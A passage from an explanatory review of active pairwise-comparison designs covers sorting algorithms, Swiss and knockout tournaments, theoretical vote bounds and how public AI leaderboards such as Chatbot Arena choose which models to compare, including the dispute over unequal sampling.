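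There is little evidence that the ranking stabilized. The researchers checked how far topics moved after every 200 new votes. For most of the experiment, the average topic moved about ten places each time, and this fell to nearly zero only after 5,000 votes, just before the data ended. A longer run would show whether the ranking had settled. The researchers also did not run a random design for comparison, so it is unclear how many votes ASAP saved.

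The researchers rented a server with 64 GB of memory to run ASAP. The algorithm cannot use ties, so they told annotators to choose at random in most cases where two items seemed equal, and left the 382 ties that people did record out of the ranking. When they later divided the ranking into eight levels, only 30% of the tied pairs fell on the same level, and the rest were one level apart.

Adding a topic later took few votes. Sas and colleagues removed each topic in turn and put its votes back one at a time until it stayed within three places of its final rank. This took 22 votes on average, whether they added the votes in ASAP's order or at random. Using only the last 20 votes that ASAP had chosen for the topic reduced the average to 15, probably because by then ASAP had a rough estimate of the topic's rank and was comparing it with topics ranked nearby.

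## Sorting, matchmaking and the number of comparisons theory requires

Hybrid-MST and ASAP calculate the value of a comparison before choosing it. Several older rules provide much of the same benefit without this calculation, because they tend to pair items that are close in quality. Some are sorting algorithms from computer science, and others are rules for matching opponents in games and sports.

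### Quicksort with human votes

Quicksort is a standard algorithm for sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. It picks a random item, called the pivot, and compares every other item with it. Winners go into one list and losers into another. It then sorts each list in the same way, until no list has more than one item. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) studies what happens when the comparisons are noisy votes.

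Take five images, from A (the best) to E (the worst), and suppose that every vote is right.

1. The pivot is C. Four votes put A and B above it, and D and E below it.
2. One vote puts A above B.
3. One vote puts D above E.

This takes votes on six of the ten pairs. Unlucky pivot choices can raise that to all ten, and the average is 7.4. For 20 images, the average is about 71 of the 190 pairs. A single sort never shows the same pair twice.

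Quicksort also concentrates on close pairs. If every vote is right, it always compares neighbours in the ranking, because no other comparison can determine their order. It compares items two places apart in two sorts out of three, and the best and worst of 20 images in only one sort out of ten.

Now suppose that in the first step a voter prefers E to C. If neighbouring images have a score gap of 1, this happens 12% of the time. E joins A and B in the upper list. If B is the next pivot, correct votes put A above it and E below it, and the final order is A, B, E, C, D. The mistaken vote was between C and E, but E is now above D as well. Nobody compared D and E; quicksort ordered them this way because E beat C and C beat D.

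Maystre and Grossglauser prove a limit on this damage. The total number of places by which items miss their correct ranks is at most twice the sum of the rank distances in the wrong votes. The wrong vote here was between C and E, which are two places apart, so the limit is 4. The total reaches that limit, because E is two places too high and C and D are each one place too low. Under the Bradley-Terry model, wrong votes between items far apart in rank do the most damage but are also the rarest.

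They also prove that a single sort works well on long lists if the gaps between neighbours are random and have the same average throughout the list. If that average is 1, the expected error is at most four places per item, however long the list. No method that shows each pair at most once can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because it gets at most one vote on each pair of neighbours.

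### Repeated sorts

Sorting again with new pivots gives the images another chance to be compared with each other. Suppose the second sort uses D and then B as pivots, and all six votes are right. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the 12 votes, with a weak prior because A has never lost, gives the order A, B, C, E, D. E is now below C but still above D, because E once beat C, and C has beaten D twice. If a third sort uses C as its first pivot and has no mistakes, the fit to all 18 votes gives the correct order.

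Maystre and Grossglauser recommend keeping the votes, discarding the rankings that the sorts produce, and fitting a model at the end. The experiment can then stop at any point, even in the middle of a sort. They also considered taking a majority over the separate rankings, a method proven to put nearly all items in the right place after about n log⁶ n comparisons. This guarantee isn't much use in practice because, ignoring constants, n log⁶ n is smaller than n² only for lists of more than about 24 million items. In their simulations, fitting a model to the votes also gave better rankings than the majority rule.

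Ranking the images by number of wins would be a mistake here. In the first sort without errors, C has two wins and B has one, although B beat C. C was the pivot, so it was compared with the two weakest images, while B was compared only with A and C. A fitted model accounts for the strength of the opponents.

In a simulation with 200 items, repeated sorting gave slightly worse rankings than methods based on information gain, and both did far better than random pairs. Maystre and Grossglauser also replayed a survey in which 5,000 people had each ranked ten of 100 kinds of sushi. From about 1,000 votes onwards, sorting did as well as information gain. Sorting chose 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while information gain took several hours. Nearest-pair sampling got worse as votes accumulated because it used more and more of them on a few pairs that were very hard to separate.

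Their largest test had 6,120 animated images, ranked by how well they expressed happiness. The researchers fitted scores to 106,887 real votes and then simulated new votes from those scores. After a million votes, about a twentieth of a standard trial, the total error in the ranks was 14% larger with random pairs than with Quicksort and 23% larger than with Mergesort, another sorting algorithm. Mergesort needed only about half as many votes as random pairs to reach the same accuracy. The researchers left out information gain because, even with 1,000 items, it took 40 seconds or more to choose one pair.

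Sorting suits crowdsourcing quite well, because votes against the same pivot don't depend on each other. For 20 images, 19 people could cast the first 19 votes at the same time. But every new sort starts from scratch and compares its first pivot with every other item, so some votes go to obvious pairs even late in the experiment. The higher RMSE of sorting methods in the ASAP study also suggests that sorting is better at finding the order than the scores.

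### Swiss pairing

A Swiss tournament pairs items that have won about the same number of votes so far. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, used one to rank 150 documents, with an AI judge casting the votes:

1. Pair the items at random for the first round.
2. After each round, count each item's wins.
3. Shuffle the items that have equal wins, then sort the whole list by wins.
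4. Starting from the bottom, pair each item with the unpaired item closest to it in wins that it has not already met.

The shuffle stops the original order of the list from influencing the pairs. In later rounds, an item may have to sit out because it has no new opponent left.

A common minimum is log₂ n rounds, rounded up, for n items. If the better item always wins, the number of unbeaten items roughly halves each round, so five rounds leave one winner out of 20. Five rounds can't establish the full order, however, because they produce 50 votes of at most one bit each, and identifying the full order of 20 images takes 61 bits.

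*DR-Arena* (2026), which ranks AI research agents, started with random pairs and then ran four Swiss rounds instead of the minimum of three, to reduce the effect of early luck. With only six agents, four rounds without repeats cover 12 of the 15 possible pairs, which saves very little. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks AI models as therapists, reports that four rounds gave nearly the same ranking as comparing every pair, at about half the cost. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for AI-written jokes, pairs models with similar ratings and gives priority to pairs that have met least often. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the matches, which avoids the problem with counting wins. All these tournaments used AI judges, so they provide little evidence about noisy human votes.

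Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated human votes on 100 items. With about 550 votes, Swiss pairing gave more accurate scores than random pairing, and a variant that chose pairs with a high p(1-p) did even better. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 votes to overtake the variant, which used fewer than 2,500. They call the variant's rule information gain, but it ignores how uncertain the scores are, so it is closer to nearest-pair sampling.

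The saving may not be entirely due to the choice of pairs, because the two designs also differed in scoring. The Swiss tournament updated Elo ratings as it went along, while the random design used a Bradley-Terry fit. Quicksort did badly in these simulations, but Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos scored its results by counting wins, which probably explains much of the difference from Maystre and Grossglauser's results.

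### TrueSkill matchmaking

*TrueSkill(TM)* (Herbrich and Graepel, 2006) presents a rating system that generalises Elo. The system stores an uncertainty for each player as well as a skill, allows for draws, and can work out individual skills from team results. Online games use such ratings to match players of similar skill, because even games are more fun. The results of even games are also the hardest to predict, so matchmaking is a kind of active sampling, although this isn't its main purpose.

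Microsoft estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to identify skill in two-player games, and up to three times as many in less favourable conditions, such as when there are few well-matched opponents. For 20 images, this would be 120 to 360 votes, since each vote involves two images. In eight-player games without teams, TrueSkill needs only three games per player, because one finishing order contains 28 pairwise results.

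*Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) applied TrueSkill to people's judgements of translation systems. Inclusion Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, also favours pairs of models with similar ratings.

### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament finds a winner from n items in n-1 matches, or 19 matches for 20 images. It is much less useful for ranking the rest, because the second-best image may meet the best one in the first round and be eliminated.

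Even the winner is unreliable if each match is a single noisy vote. Suppose the best of 16 images would win 73% of votes against any of the others. Its chance of winning the required four matches in a row is only 29%. With three votes per match, the chance rises to 46%.

One improvement is to arrange the draw so that the strongest items don't meet early. *ArenaRL* (2026) did this while training AI agents, with an AI judge comparing eight attempts at each task. The agents reached an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% when the judge compared every pair of attempts. Swiss and double-elimination tournaments did worse. Another is to use more information from each match. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), the judge gives each answer a mark in every match, and the answer's final score is the average of its marks.

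A third approach is to run many knockouts and combine their results. *Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) holds a separate knockout among AI models for every prompt, with a new random draw each time. An AI judge compares the two models' answers in each match, and *Arena-Lite* then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results of all the matches. Good models play more matches because they stay in longer.

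They also tested the usual practice of comparing every model with the same baseline model. For 19 models and 500 prompts, this takes 9,500 comparisons, while the knockouts take 9,000. That is only 5% fewer, but each knockout match involves two of the ranked models, so the average model takes part in nearly twice as many comparisons. Also, if two models both beat the baseline, the results don't show which of them is better.

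Son and colleagues compared both rankings with that of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. The table gives the median Spearman correlation over 500 trials.

| AI judge | Prompts | Knockouts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 0.933 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 0.850 | 0.820 |
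| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 0.552 | 0.592 |

Knockouts usually did slightly better, but the choice of judge mattered far more. With 19 models, the difference between 0.964 and 0.970 amounts to about three swaps of neighbouring models. Knockouts had a larger advantage in simulations, though in the formula given for the simulated judge, the probabilities of the two possible results don't add up to 1.

These results are weak evidence of how many human votes a knockout would save. Son and colleagues used human votes only in the reference ranking, not in the tournaments. They also did not compare knockouts with random pairs, which many arenas use, or with an active method. Their baseline was a star design, which compares every model with one central model and works poorly when many items are much better or worse than the central one.

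A knockout would also be harder to run with human voters than with an AI judge. With 19 models it has five rounds, and each round has to wait for the previous one. Every match needs a winner, and human voters often don't choose one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of AI judges, filtered a large set of human arena votes in stages, and one stage removed 27% of the remaining votes because they did not select a single answer.

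### Perfect votes and known features

Theory gives a minimum number of comparisons that any method needs, and the simplest case is when every vote is right. There are n! possible orders of n items, and each vote can at best rule out half of those that remain. Any method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) votes, a number that grows roughly as n log n. Good sorting algorithms come close to this minimum.

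| Items | Possible pairs | Minimum number of perfect votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 62 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 |

Random pairs are far less efficient, because the only way to order two neighbours in the ranking is to compare them directly. Even if voters judge 171 of the 190 possible pairs of 20 images, chosen at random, there is only a 12% chance that they judge all 19 pairs of neighbours.

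*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows that far fewer votes are enough if the items' features are known in advance. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each item is a point in d-dimensional space, and that a person prefers whichever item is closer to their ideal point. For example, if coffees differ only in strength and sweetness, d is 2, and the ideal point is the person's favourite combination.

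Each answer then shows which side of the line halfway between the two coffees contains the ideal point. The lines for all the pairs divide the space into regions, each corresponding to one ranking. For 100 coffees there are about 12 million regions, so 24 answers could in principle be enough to find the ranking, compared with 525 if any order is possible.

Their algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order. It queries a pair only if the earlier answers do not already determine the result, and such pairs become rare as the region containing the ideal point shrinks. If all possible rankings are equally likely, the average number of queries is at most a constant times d log n. In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of queries.

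The proof requires every answer to fit the ideal point exactly. If answers are sometimes wrong at random, the algorithm can repeat each question and take the majority answer, which raises the number of questions to about d log² n. Repeating a question doesn't help if the same person keeps giving the same wrong answer. In that case, the algorithm compares both items with others that probably lie between them and takes a vote among the results, but it can guarantee only part of the ranking.

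Jamieson and Nowak tested this last version on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With two dimensions, it used 14.5% of the possible pairs, and its rankings disagreed with people's judgements on 31% of pairs. A two-dimensional map based on all the data disagreed on 23%. Much of the error therefore came from assuming that two dimensions are enough. The method is also designed to learn one person's preferences, but voters in a crowd probably have different ideal points.

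### The cost of a small gap

With noisy votes, the number needed depends mainly on how close the items are. The simplest example is two images and a majority vote. If the better image wins each vote with probability p, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at most a 5% chance of a wrong majority after

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{2\,(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

votes. The next table applies this to the Bradley-Terry model. The guarantee is cautious, so the last column gives a more realistic number from the normal approximation.

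| Score gap | Win rate of the better image | Guaranteed to be enough | Roughly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 42 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 154 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 604 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 2,401 | 1,080 |

Halving the gap between two items quadruples the number of votes needed to rank them, because halving the error takes four times as many votes. No choice of pairs can avoid this, but an active method can limit the extra votes to items that are close.

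### Ranking by win rate

Many theoretical results don't assume the Bradley-Terry model and instead use a ranking by average win rate, τ, which is an item's chance of beating an opponent chosen at random from the other items. If the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model holds, this ranking matches the order of the model's scores, but the win rate also makes sense when preferences are circular. An item's win rate depends on which other items are included, so if preferences don't follow such a model, adding a group of weak items could change the order of two strong ones.

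Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed the simplest way to estimate this order, which is to count wins. With a random design, counting wins finds the top k items with high probability if the gap in win rate between items k and k+1 is at least

$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{nr}}$$

where r is the average number of votes per pair. They also prove that if the gap is below 1/7 of the square root, there are cases in which every method fails at least one time in seven. In this sense, counting wins is optimal up to a constant factor.

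However, the constant is large. The two limits on the gap differ by a factor of 56, which means a factor of about 3,100 in votes. For 20 images, the guarantee cannot apply before 39 standard trials, because until then it requires a larger gap than is possible.

Counting wins works much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. Shah and Wainwright simulated six kinds of votes on 500 items and compared counting with Spectral MLE, a method built on the Bradley-Terry model. When there were enough votes, counting always found the right top 125. Spectral MLE did too when the votes followed the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model, but it often failed otherwise, for example when two groups of voters had opposite preferences. Counting was also more accurate on three sets of real votes, about piano notes, spelling mistakes and distances between cities.

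All this depends on choosing pairs at random. Quicksort and Swiss pairing match strong items with strong opponents, so win counts become misleading, as in the example with B and C.

### Active ranking without a model

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, combine win rates with active sampling. Their algorithm can find the top k items, the full order, or any other division of the ranking into groups:

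1. Compare every unplaced item with a random opponent and update its win rate.
2. Put a confidence interval around each win rate.
3. When an item's interval shows which group it belongs to, place it there and stop testing it.
4. Continue until every item has a place.

Placed items can still appear as opponents, so an item's win rate keeps the same meaning throughout. When the aim is the top k, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap in win rate between item i and the nearest item on the other side of the boundary. That is item k+1 for the top k items and item k for all the others. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is

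$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

The same formula applies to the full order, with $\Delta_i$ as the gap between item i and its closest neighbour. Heckel and colleagues prove that no method that works without a model can do much better when all win probabilities are between 3/8 and 5/8.

Knowing that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided no pair's outcome is close to certain. The model rules out most patterns of preferences, but it can still produce any possible set of win rates, and the ranking is just as hard to find when it does.

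The model can still be useful in practice, because the result ignores constant factors and halving the number of votes would matter to anyone paying for them. The result also doesn't apply when some outcomes are nearly certain. If the better item always wins, a sorting method can find the best item with about n log n comparisons, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs about n² log n because it keeps choosing opponents at random.

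In simulations with ten items, their algorithm needed fewer votes to find the best item than two methods that rely on the model or similar assumptions, except when the outcomes of the most one-sided pairs were nearly certain. When they replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, the other two methods needed many more votes and often gave the wrong answer, while theirs still worked.

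Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, adapt the idea to arenas where AI models have separate scores for tasks such as coding and mathematics. Their method searches for every model that no other model beats on all the tasks, and stops testing a model once it is clear whether it qualifies. The number of comparisons required again grows as one over the squared gap, up to logarithmic factors. In tests on real arena votes, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than uniform sampling.

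### When active sampling helps most

These formulas also suggest when active sampling is worth using. A random design gives every item the same number of votes, so each item must get as many as the hardest one needs, and the total is about n divided by the square of the smallest gap that matters. An active method gives that many votes only to the items that are hard to place. The table compares the two for 20 images, ignoring constants and logarithms, in units of 1/g², where g is the basic gap in win rate.

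| Aim | Gaps | Random | Active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | All equal to g | 20 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Top five | Five equally good, 15 equally bad, g between the groups | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Full order | All equal to g | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Full order | All equal to g, except one of g/10 | 2,000 | 218 | 9.2 |

The ratios are only a rough guide, partly because Heckel and colleagues' algorithm uses each vote to update just one of the two items, which wastes some information. Still, active sampling clearly saves many comparisons when a few items are much harder to place than the rest, either because the gaps are uneven or because only the boundary of a shortlist matters. For top-k problems with evenly spaced items, the saving grows with the length of the list and can reach a factor of about n.

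Active sampling saves little when every item is equally hard to place. If all 20 images have very similar scores and the aim is the full order, every pair of neighbours needs many votes, and there are no easy decisions to take votes from. This fits the earlier result that ASAP spread its comparisons almost evenly when the scores were in a narrow range.

When images are evenly spaced but far apart, many matches between random opponents would have obvious results. Sorting and information gain avoid such matches, so they can save many comparisons. The table would still give a ratio of 1 for the full order, but it assumes random opponents and so doesn't include this saving.

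Real lists often have uneven gaps between items. Heckel and colleagues studied two online surveys in which people chose between proposals, one on New York City's environment and one on education. By their analysis, the win rates were spread out enough that an active method would have needed far fewer votes than a random design to find the top proposals.

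## How public AI leaderboards choose which models to compare

The largest collections of pairwise votes now come from public leaderboards of AI models. These leaderboards differ from laboratory experiments in ways that affect the choice of pairs: new models join almost every week, voting never ends, and the voters are also users, who mostly prefer to see good answers.

### An arena vote

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous AI models side by side. The user votes for the better answer or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide can keep chatting with both models before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

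Users write the prompts, so the operators mainly control which two models answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models by January 2024, and was getting 1,000 to 2,000 new votes a day. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so uniform sampling would have given each pair roughly one vote a day.

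The published method fits the Bradley-Terry model, then gives each AI model a rank of one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Several models can therefore share first place until there are enough votes to separate them.

### The 2024 sampling rule

At first the site concentrated its votes on pairs of models of similar strength. Chiang and colleagues then developed a rule to shrink the confidence intervals around all the pairs' win rates. The rule estimates how much one more vote would shrink each pair's interval, then picks a pair at random, with probability proportional to that estimated reduction.

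In a simplified form, if a pair has n votes so far and one model wins with probability p, the probability of showing that pair next is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}, \qquad v = p(1-p)$$

| Win rate of the better model | Votes so far | Expected shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0074 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.0044 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.00025 |

The number of votes a pair already has affects its chance of being chosen far more than the closeness of the models does, because the shrinkage is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{v}/n^{3/2}$. A lopsided pair is 40% less likely to be chosen than an even pair with the same number of votes, while an even pair with 100 votes is 30 times less likely to be chosen than one with 10.

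The rule therefore stays close to uniform sampling. Over a long run, the number of votes on a pair becomes proportional to the fifth root of v, so a 90-10 pair gets 82% as many votes as an even pair, and a 99-1 pair gets about half as many. In the published version, v also rises when the site has rarely shown a pair, which makes vote counts matter even more.

The rule does send many more votes to new models than uniform sampling would. Suppose 20 equally good models have 100 votes on every pair, and a new model of the same quality has 10 votes against each of them. The new model's 20 pairs would get about 76% of the next votes, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

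### Votes saved by the 2024 rule

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and generated new votes from those scores.

| Target | Random pairs | 2024 rule | Votes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates of all pairs, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The rule substantially reduced the number of votes needed to estimate win rates, but it hardly helped with the scores that leaderboards use to rank models. This is probably because it treats each pair separately. Random sampling leaves some pairs with few votes by chance, so their win rates are poorly measured, and the rule fixes this by evening out the counts. A shortage of votes on one pair matters much less for the scores, because votes on other pairs provide indirect evidence about the same two models.

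The rule can treat two pairs as equally urgent when one is two established models with 1,000 votes each but only 10 against each other, and the other is a newcomer whose only 10 votes are against one established model. If all the models are about equally good, both pairs have an expected shrinkage of 0.0074. But the gap between the established models is already known to within about 0.09, and the newcomer's gap only to within about 0.64, so the next vote on the newcomer's pair has more than 40 times the expected information gain.

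### Arena's current policy

Arena now typically gives each public model the same chance of appearing in a battle, according to its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026. The operators can adjust these chances to protect the leaderboard or improve the user experience, for instance by showing new and leading models more often. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. The other battles can test unreleased models.

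The 2024 rule calculated a probability for each pair from the votes so far. The current policy is about how often each model appears and gives no formula for the adjustments, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how often any two models should be compared. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a later version of the policy, also covers agent mode. It keeps the words "typically uniform" but no longer mentions new and leading models. Whether the sampling itself changed is unclear.

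According to both versions, Arena reweights the votes when it fits the scores, so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting does not add votes, so a model that rarely appears will still have a wide confidence interval.

Arena lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. If the opponents were equally good and their scores were known, 1,000 votes would give a 95% interval of about ±22 points on the Elo scale. Narrowing that to ±5 points would take more than 18,000 votes.

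Another way to narrow the intervals is to collect more votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that converts 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly sampled models. These votes have counted towards the leaderboards since May 12. They introduce biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. The extra votes probably improve precision more than a slightly better choice of pairs would, given how little the 2024 rule reduced the number of votes needed to estimate scores.

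### An undecided top place

Even with this many votes, the order at the top can remain very uncertain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the first-placed model had a rank set of 1 to 29. Sargent and colleagues add that the top five models' rank sets contained 27 ranks on average. A reader could not conclude from this leaderboard that the first-placed model was better at mathematics than most of the next 28.

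Small gaps take many votes to measure. If two models are 10 Elo points apart, the better one wins 51.4% of the time, and a site would need about 4,600 votes on that pair for the expected lead to be just large enough for a 95% interval to exclude zero. If the site had 50 about equally matched models and sampled pairs uniformly, it would need about 227,000 votes in total to measure the same gap as precisely. Those votes would also measure the other 1,224 gaps, but a site that mainly wanted to know which of the two models was better could find out with 2% as many votes, all on that pair.

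Close rankings also depend heavily on a few votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that removing five votes or reversing three was enough to put a different model first in a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, mostly because the top two models were nearly tied. When they looked at ranks further down the list and required a change clear enough that the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap, it took 13 times as many vote changes on average across their datasets.

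### The dispute over unequal sampling

In April 2025, critics accused Chatbot Arena of favouring a few large companies. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimated each group's share of the data from how often its models appeared:

| Models | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
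| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

These shares depend partly on how many models a company enters and how long those models stay on the site, so they do not prove that the site favoured any particular model. Singh and colleagues therefore looked at the share of each day's battles that included a given model. They counted 243 public models, of which 205 had almost stopped appearing. Uniform sampling of the remaining 38 would put each model in about 5% of battles. The highest daily share for any Google or OpenAI model was 34%, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

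The daily figures come from about 5,800 battles that the researchers collected over three months, an average of roughly 65 a day. With so few battles, a model's daily share varies a lot by chance, and its highest daily share will be well above its usual level. A model with a 15% chance of appearing in each battle could easily reach 26% on its best day. Chance probably inflates the figures for the most-shown models but is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 34% and 3.3%.

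Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear less often than proprietary models.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not deny that sampling was unequal. It says the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the user experience, and that the largest labs often have several of the best models. It also disputes a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, giving 40.9% for all open models. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

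The two sides also disagree about what companies gain when their models appear more often. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model and can train on those prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so its results are weak evidence about human votes on the live site. Training on the prompts users send would probably still help to some extent, though LMArena's objection is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect.

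Private testing adds to the imbalance because unreleased models also take part in battles. Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Testing many versions and publishing only the best can also inflate a score. If 27 identical models each had 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, the luckiest would score about 22 Elo points too high on average. LMArena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. The same calculation gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate looks reasonable, but it covers only luck. When the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one also gives a real improvement on the kind of prompt that arena users write.

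Singh and colleagues recommend going back to the 2024 rule. This would probably make the sampling much more even, since the rule is close to uniform and doesn't depend on a company's size. But a company with ten models on the site would still get about ten times as much data as a company with one, and possibly more if its models were newer.

### Statistical reasons and product reasons

Leaderboards have good statistical reasons to sample models unequally. New models need votes quickly, models of similar strength need more votes to tell apart, and the top of the list may matter more than the bottom. Leaderboards also have product reasons, which apply even if the ranking doesn't improve. Users prefer good answers, companies want to test models before release, and some models cost more to run than others. On Inclusion Arena, another public leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max replaces any model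 whose connection fails, so it collects extra votes.

Showing the leading models more often can serve both purposes. For example, a site with 40 models might give each of the top ten four times the usual weight when it draws the two models for a battle.

| Battle | Uniform sampling | Top ten favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Both models in the top ten | 6% | 31% |
| One in the top ten, one outside | 38% | 51% |
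| Both outside the top ten | 56% | 18% |

The top ten models get five times as many votes against each other, which is what a site needs to find the best model. Each of the other 30 appears in 2.9% of battles instead of 5%, which makes its confidence interval about 30% wider, or more if it often loses heavily to the leaders. This benefits users and people choosing between top models, but developers of smaller models get a less precise score and less data.

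A site that chooses models for statistical precision would show a model less often once it was well measured, however popular it was, whereas a site that aims to please users would keep showing it. Vote counts can therefore help distinguish these aims. If a leading model keeps appearing at a high rate long after its interval has become narrower than the other models' intervals, precision is unlikely to be the reason.

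Arena can retire a model when a newer version exists, or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones. This leaves more votes for models that people still use. However, Singh and colleagues found that the site officially listed only 47 models as retired, while 205 had almost stopped appearing without any announcement. Arena has since promised to record all retirements publicly.

A retired model can still affect the ranking of other models because its votes connect them to each other. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from their set of 57,477 votes by deleting the 6.2% that involved it. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places. Deleting votes is more drastic than retiring a model normally is, since a site can stop showing a model and keep its old votes.

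### Choosing pairs by their effect on all scores

The 2024 rule evaluates one pair at a time, and optimal design can improve on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, propose choosing each arena battle by its Fisher information about all the models' scores. A site can use either A-optimality, which minimizes the total variance of the scores, or D-optimality, both described earlier. Liu and colleagues report that their method was more efficient and reliable than existing ones on both simulated and real data.

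Either criterion would assign the next vote to the newcomer in the earlier example, because the two established models are already well measured through their other opponents. Neither criterion gives extra weight to first place, so site operators who care mainly about the top of the list would have to add that weight themselves.

### Placement matches and proximity sampling

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard with simpler rules, which are easier to run on a live service. The leaderboard is built into two apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for practical tasks. During ordinary conversations, the apps occasionally show answers from two or three anonymous models and ask the user to pick the best. By July 2025, the leaderboard had collected 501,003 comparisons from 46,611 users, covering 49 models. About 98% of the comparisons came from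 one app, so the ranking mostly reflects what that app's users like.

A new model first plays placement matches, which find its approximate rank by binary search:

1. Take the models already ranked, or a narrower range if there is good reason to expect one.
2. Have the new model play a fixed number of battles against the model in the middle of the range.
3. If it wins more than it loses, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise, keep the lower half.
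4. Repeat until fewer than three models remain, or stop early if the win rate is close to 50%.
5. Calculate a starting score from the last opponent's score and the win rate against it.

With 49 models, this takes about five rounds. An early mistake could put a model in the wrong half, but large mistakes are unlikely. If each round has 100 battles, a model that truly wins 55% of the time would lose more battles than it wins in about one round in seven. A result that close to even would probably end the search anyway, and the model's starting score would be not far from its true score.

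After placement, proximity sampling begins. It only compares models whose scores differ by less than a threshold, with a few exceptions for models that have no close neighbours. Among the eligible pairs, it favours those with few previous comparisons. The first model drawn is likely to be one that has rarely been compared with some of its neighbours, and its opponent is likely to be one of those neighbours.

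Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with scores spread over 1,000 Elo points. A threshold of about 150 points gave the lowest RMSE and the highest Kendall coefficient. At that distance the better model wins 70% of the time, so the rule excludes only fairly one-sided pairs. A much smaller threshold did worse because the comparison graph starts to resemble the chain described earlier, in which errors add up from one end to the other. A much larger threshold allows too many battles with predictable results.

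They also calculated the total variance of the scores, which was 37% lower than with random pairs at 10,000 battles and 32% lower at 1,000,000. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so random sampling would need about 1.6 times as many votes to match the 37% reduction.

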